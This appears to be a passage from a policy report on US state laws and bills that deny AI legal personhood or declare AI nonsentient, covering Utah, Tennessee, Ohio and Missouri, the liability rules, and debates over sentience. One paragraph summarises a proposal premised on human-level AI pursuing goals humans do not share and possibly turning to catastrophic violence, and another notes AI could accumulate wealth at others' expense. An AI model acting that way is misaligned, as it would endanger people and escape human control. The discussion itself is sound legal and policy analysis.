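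The Utah Attorney General's Office replied for the state in *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025) that the ban "merely codifies" an old principle, under which only humans and entities the law expressly recognises are persons. It also argued that the group lacked standing, meaning that it had suffered no injury of its own that would entitle it to sue. The group had relied on an exception for matters of great public importance. The state answered that there was "no public clamor" for animal rights, and that Utah had just passed another law abolishing the exception from 7 May 2025.

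Much of the argument about standing concerned pets. Utah allows people to leave money in trust for an animal. The Nonhuman Rights Project considers anything with at least one legal right or duty to be a legal person. It therefore considers a dog with a right to trust money a legal person, and believes the ban on personhood makes the trust unenforceable. The state argued that even if pet trusts were in danger, somebody with a pet trust should be the one to sue.

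The court dismissed the case on 8 May 2025, one day after the exception ended. Liebman reports that it did so on justiciability grounds, meaning it held that it could not decide the dispute. It did not rule on whether the ban is constitutional, and the ban remains in force. The question could return to court if a relative contests a will that favours a cat.

The group would probably have struggled even if it had had standing. Statutes normally override the common law, and, as Liebman complains, US courts have repeatedly told animal advocates to take the question of personhood to legislatures. So far, American courts have also refused to recognise animals as legal persons in states without a ban. New York's highest court rejected the elephant's case in 2022, with two judges dissenting. Colorado Lawyer's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025) summarises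 a similar case about five elephants, which the group lost in Colorado's supreme court a week before it sued Utah.

### From rivers to robots

Lawmakers in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri have since proposed bans with wording like Utah's. The question of legal rights for a body of water prompted Washington's proposal, as it had Utah's ban. In November 2024, voters in Everett approved a measure that gave the Snohomish River watershed legal rights and let residents sue to enforce them. A ban like Utah's would prevent other cities from doing the same and would incidentally deny legal personhood to AI.

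Tennessee's law is the first of the four to leave out animals and nature. Its sponsors, Republicans Michele Reneau and Mark Pody, gave reasons that concerned only AI. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies appointing AI-powered robots as chief executives, candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run chatbots for public office, and deaths linked to AI companions.

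Tennessee's SB 837, as enacted, clarifies that the word "person" in the Tennessee Code excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines of every kind, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. A broader version, summarised in LegiList's *SB 837* (2026), would also have defined "human being", "life" and "natural person". The Senate passed the bill by 26 votes to 6 on 6 April 2026, and the House passed it by 93 to 2 two days later. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Governor Bill Lee signed it, and it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April.

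The definition addresses some of the sponsors' worries better than others. It prevents a chatbot from holding any office that a Tennessee statute reserves for a person. It does much less about deaths linked to AI companions, because a grieving family would sue the company that made the chatbot, which was already a legal person.

The Oklahoma House voted 94 to 2 to pass House Bill 3546, a ban on AI personhood proposed by Cody Maynard, a Republican, and sent it to the Senate. Maynard said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He had heard of people trying to marry AI companions and asking whether such systems were sentient. He also wanted to prevent companies from blaming their AI for accidents. In 2017, critics of the European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons had a similar fear, that personhood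 would shield companies from liability. A representative in Ohio has proposed a similar ban.

Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, agreed with Maynard that AI personhood could let the people who build a system escape responsibility for it. But he thought it was more pressing to determine whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which is unclear in some states. The liability rules for the two are very different, and a personhood ban does not settle which ones apply, a question that lawyers for injured users already have to argue.

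*Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported the most recent proposal in September. Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington, Kentucky, is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability. Denying personhood would stop a defendant from naming the AI system as the real offender, but it would only partly prevent people from using AI to avoid liability. Most serious crimes require intent or recklessness, so if a system commits fraud that its user neither wanted nor foresaw, prosecutors would still have to prove the user's state of mind. For such cases, Kentucky would need a rule about what people must do to supervise their AI systems.

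Camuel's bill and the House votes in Tennessee and Oklahoma suggest that denying legal personhood to AI alone is much less partisan than denying it to lakes and animals as well.

### States that recognise animal sentience

Some states have passed laws about sentience itself, but only for animals. Since 2013, Oregon's animal cruelty law has included a finding that animals are sentient beings that can feel pain, stress and fear. The finding is a reason for requiring people to treat animals decently, but it gives animals no rights of their own.

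In Oregon, the new carer of a neglected horse named Justice sued the horse's former owner, in the horse's name, for the cost of treating his injuries. The state's Court of Appeals held in 2022 that an animal cannot sue, and its supreme court declined to review the decision. The ruling had much the same effect as Utah's personhood ban, even though Oregon had no such ban and its legislature had declared horses sentient.

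California's legislature made a similar finding about octopuses in 2024, when it banned farming them for food and selling farmed ones. It described them as intelligent, sentient animals that experience pain, stress and fear. The ban was a precaution, since the state had no octopus farms. Washington had banned octopus farming earlier that year. A state could have both such a law and a personhood ban like Utah's, because the duty not to farm octopuses falls on people and companies.

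## US bills that declare AI nonsentient

Lawmakers in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin have proposed bills that would go further than the four enacted laws by declaring that AI systems are not sentient as well as denying them legal personhood. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican who chairs the Ohio House's technology committee, introduced the best known of these bills, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, on 23 September 2025. It declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". It also denies them any form of legal personhood and forbids treating them as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The bill does not define sentience or consciousness.

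The Ohio bill defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", such as problem solving, and that produces outputs by computation, including by "rules-based logic". *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports that Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, told the committee that this would cover spellcheckers and satellite navigation. The broad definition hardly affects the declaration that AI is nonsentient, since nobody thinks a spellchecker has feelings, but it would extend the duties and liability rules later in the bill to a great deal of ordinary software.

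The bill would bar an AI system from marrying a human or another AI system, serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, or owning property. Idaho's ban does not stop a company from handing its decisions to software. The bar on company office would only partly address this gap, because a human director could hold the title and follow the software's advice every time. Whatever an AI system earns or creates would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Those may be three different people, and the bill does not specify which of them has priority.

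### An AI agent that loses a customer's money

Suppose an Ohio investment firm licenses an AI agent from a developer and lets it manage customers' savings. The agent misreads one customer's instruction and loses $30,000 of her money.

The customer cannot sue the agent, because the bill voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable. The obvious defendant is the firm, because the bill makes harm the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" and counts anyone who deploys a system as an owner. This clause does not mention fault, so she could argue that the firm must pay however careful it was. But another clause says that an owner who fails to supervise an AI system may be negligent, which would add little if owners were liable without fault. A court would have to decide whether liability requires fault. If the customer had run the agent herself through an app, she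 would be the user who directed it, and the loss might be her own responsibility.

She could also seek compensation from the developer, who is liable if a defect in the agent's design caused the harm, "consistent with principles of product liability". Scott told the committee that product liability law generally excludes software because it is not a tangible product. Product liability law also deals mainly with injuries and property damage, so it might not cover a purely financial loss. However, the bill's definition of "owner" includes anyone who "creates" an AI system. A court could read that as making the developer responsible even without a defect, which would contradict the defect rule.

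If the firm has no money, she can pursue its parent company only by proving something close to bad faith, such as that the parent deliberately underfunded the firm to avoid paying damages. If an honest firm went bankrupt, she would get nothing, much as she would have from an electronic person with an empty fund under the European proposal.

None of these results depends on whether the agent can feel anything, so the customer's position would be the same if the legislature deleted the nonsentience declaration.

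### The hearings in Ohio

The committee held three hearings in October and November 2025. TechNet, a trade association whose members include leading AI firms, opposed the bill and called its liability rules "an existential risk" for developers. It argued that product liability law already covered defective design, which Scott disputed. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill because it would stop a company from deploying an AI agent and then denying responsibility for the damage.

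Claggett promised amendments, in particular a tighter definition of AI. A year later, the Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* still listed the introduced text as the current version and the bill as in committee. The session ends this month, so the bill will almost certainly lapse, and a legislator would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

### Missouri and Wisconsin

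Missouri's version came first, in 2025. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1462*, an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", has the same declaration, the same prohibitions and very similar liability rules. Its sponsor, Representative Amato, introduced it again in 2026. The House Committee on Emerging Issues combined it with a similar bill and approved the result 10 to 0, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*. The committee had softened the text for industry by exempting negligent developers from punitive damages if they had followed set standards for managing risk. The last action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) is another favourable vote, 9 to 0, on 30 March.

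The Missouri Senate went further when Senator Joe Nicola merged similar language from another of his bills into SB 1012, as Government Technology reported. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* says that no government entity shall grant an AI system personhood, "nor be considered to possess consciousness". The merged text is poorly drafted because, read literally, it denies consciousness to government entities instead of AI systems.

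The Senate passed a later version on 6 May 2026. Six days later the House Committee on Emerging Issues voted "Do Not Pass", according to FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*, and the session ended that week. The committee probably did not reject the bill over its declaration that AI is nonsentient, which it had backed unanimously in the House bill. The trade association NetChoice sent the committee its objections on the day of the vote (Bos, 2026, *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*). It objected to unlimited liability, damages of $1,000 per violation under the bill's chatbot rules, and a short deadline, but not to calling AI nonsentient.

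Wisconsin's AB 959 would have declared AI systems not conscious, sentient or self-aware and barred them from marrying or holding any other legal rights or responsibilities, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The bill did not become law.

### The sponsors' reasons and their evidence

Claggett's main practical reason is accountability. He wants courts to be able to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". He told Fox News that there should be no question about the legal status of AI, "no matter how sophisticated". The marriage ban is meant to keep AI systems from acquiring a spouse's power to make medical and financial decisions.

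Claggett's other reason is religious. He holds that only humans bear the image of God (*imago dei*) and that no synthetic intelligence can share it, however well developed. He told Evans that the bill tries to define "what is sentient and what will forever and always be non-sentient", and added that a donkey able to speak would still not be human. That example supports denying personhood to a machine that talks, but it does not support declaring the machine nonsentient, because donkeys are sentient. If creatures that do not bear God's image can feel pain, the doctrine is not evidence that AI systems feel nothing.

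In Missouri, supporters testified that the law should not let anyone regard AI as something like a person, and that people easily mistake AI-generated content for real content. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reported that Senator Mike Moon, who sponsored another nonsentience bill, had tried an AI companion and was struck that it never told him he was wrong. These are reasons to worry about how chatbots affect people, but they are not evidence about whether chatbots feel.

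There is little sign that legislators looked for such evidence. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists six witnesses: Claggett, an AI company, a medical freedom group and the witnesses from TechNet, the Alliance for Secure AI and Cleveland State. None represented a body that studies consciousness. Missouri's official summary of testimony mentions no scientific evidence. By contrast, the British review of crabs and octopuses assessed more than 300 studies.

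### Whether a statute can settle the question

Heather Alexander, a human rights lawyer, and Jonathan Simon, a philosopher, think today's AI systems are unlikely to be sentient, but they object to a law declaring AI nonsentient. In *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025), they argued that whether a being has feelings is a question of fact and "not a matter for the law to decide".

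Defenders can reply that the declaration is a deeming clause, which requires courts to treat something a certain way whether or not the description is true. A tax law, for example, can treat someone who spends most of the year in a state as its resident even if their home is elsewhere. The wording mostly supports this reply. Ohio's declaration applies "for all purposes under the laws of this state", and Missouri's has a similar limit. Ohio's further sentence, that no AI system shall "be considered" conscious, has no such limit, but a court would probably read one into it. Claggett's claim about what will "forever and always" be nonsentient goes well beyond deeming, but courts apply the text, not the sponsor's interviews.

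A deeming clause normally has some legal effect. A tax residence rule, for example, determines who pays tax. Ohio's bill, however, attaches no consequence to nonsentience, since its rules on marriage, property and liability do not depend on it. The clause would have its effect later. If somebody brought good evidence that an AI system was suffering, a court would have to disregard it. A future Ohio law protecting sentient beings in general might not cover AI unless it said so expressly. The clause would therefore mainly block protection for AI systems that turned out to be sentient, which is hard to defend without taking a view on the science.

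Tony Rost, who directs The Harder Problem, fears a subtler effect, that regulators might treat AI's inner states as a closed subject. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, he recalled that Congress in 1996 forbade a federal health agency to use certain funds to promote gun control. The law did not ban research on gun violence, yet funding for it fell by 96 per cent. The comparison is weak, as Rost partly admits, because the gun law restricted how a research agency could spend its money, while these bills do not affect research funding.

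### Sunset clauses and scientific triggers

Rost's larger complaint is that the bills treat current and later AI systems alike. He proposed two remedies in June 2026. One is a sunset clause, under which a law would lapse after, say, ten years unless the legislature renewed it. The other is a trigger that would require the legislature to review the law if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the understanding of AI's cognitive states had materially changed.

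A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute whenever it likes, so Rost overstates the problem when he says that such laws close the question permanently. But repeal requires somebody to use time and political influence on behalf of AI systems, and a sunset clause puts that burden on those who want to keep the law. Letting the declaration lapse would do little harm, because AI systems have no legal personhood under existing law and would not acquire it when the declaration expired. In a bill like Ohio's, the sunset clause should cover only the declaration, because otherwise the liability rules would expire too.

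The trigger is harder to make work. A state cannot require the National Academies to study the question, and scientists who disagree about which theory of consciousness is right will also disagree about whether the understanding has "materially changed".

Rost cites the United Kingdom as a model, saying it set up a permanent advisory committee "rather than legislating which species qualify". This is wrong, because the 2022 Act lists the animals it covers, and the committee's statutory role is to examine government policy, not to revise the list. Ministers can add invertebrates through regulations. The equivalent in Ohio would be letting a state agency exempt certain AI systems from the declaration, which is simpler than either of Rost's proposals.

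### What AI researchers expect

Rost also says that 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. The researchers' median was 25 per cent, and the 30 per cent came from the 825 US adults who were also surveyed in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025).

| Median probability that AI systems have subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
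|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Subjective experience is also broader than sentience. The survey's definition included perceiving as well as feeling, so a system that saw colours but felt neither pleasure nor pain would count as having subjective experience. The researchers are experts on building AI, not on consciousness.

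Rost considers the figure for 2034 too low to demand precautionary governance. But a law without an end date would also apply in 2100, and the researchers' median estimate for that year is 70 per cent. The 2100 figure supports his case for a sunset clause better than the 2034 figure does.

### Whether AI personhood could be useful

Some critics want to keep AI personhood legally possible for reasons unrelated to feelings. AI Frontiers argues that an AI agent with its own goals could respond to legal incentives. Companies don't have feelings either, but fines influence them through the people who run them. A court might fine an AI agent directly or cut off its computing power.

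In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving human-level AI systems basic private law rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts. They expect such systems to pursue goals that humans do not share, and they think this could lead to catastrophic violence and that existing law makes such violence more likely. They argue that a system able to keep what it earns would gain from dealing peacefully with humans and would have something to lose by breaking the law.

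John Ehrett, a lawyer who has worked for Republicans in the US Senate, opposes AI personhood in any form. One of his objections in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett 2026) is a serious problem for Salib and Goldstein. A chatbot is an interface to a model that runs across many data centres, so it is unclear whether a court should punish the model or the interface. Copying makes this worse, because a fine on one copy may not affect the others. AI Frontiers concedes that copying could let one company create huge numbers of digital persons, and that a powerful system might use property rights to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense.

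Ehrett also predicts that personhood would shield AI companies from liability, increase their political power and make it more acceptable to replace human relationships with AI ones. He fears it would encourage people to measure human worth by intelligence, which would harm people with intellectual disabilities. That last argument works against granting AIs personhood for their intelligence, but it has less force against Salib and Goldstein, who would grant AIs rights to make humans safer.

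Even if Salib and Goldstein are right, their argument is only a weak reason to oppose a ban. AI Frontiers says that the main effect of these laws is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. A scheme of AI property rights would need rules on registration, insurance and how to seize an AI system's assets, and a legislature is much better placed than a judge to write them. A legislature that wanted such a scheme could repeal the ban in the same act.

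### Barring personhood without denying sentience

A state can refuse AI systems personhood without addressing whether they have feelings, as Utah's law does. American law treats animals the same way. Alexander and Simon point out that people cannot marry animals because animals are not persons, and that the law does not need to add that animals feel nothing. In 2017, a New York appeal court refused to recognise two chimpanzees as persons, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties but not denying that they could suffer.

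Dreksler and colleagues found much the same distinction in public opinion. They asked respondents to imagine being confident that an AI system had subjective experience. Respondents tended to agree that the system should have some protection, such as being cared for like a pet, but gave little support to civil and political rights such as voting.

Ehrett thinks the declaration may work against its sponsors. He argues that Ohio's bill, by denying that AI systems are conscious or can marry, implies that there is some reason to think they might be or could. No legislature has thought it necessary to state that a tool such as a hammer is not a person. He advises lawmakers to treat AI as a product and leave such language out. A state that only banned AI personhood could still order companies not to mistreat an AI system, just as California forbids people to farm octopuses. Declaring AI nonsentient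 would also remove that option.

To address the worry that users will come to believe a chatbot has feelings, a legislature can regulate what the chatbot tells them. Scott recommended borrowing from the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would require AI systems to disclose regularly that they are not human, which is true whether or not they are sentient. A state could also forbid companies to let their chatbots claim sentience, without taking a position on whether the claim is false.
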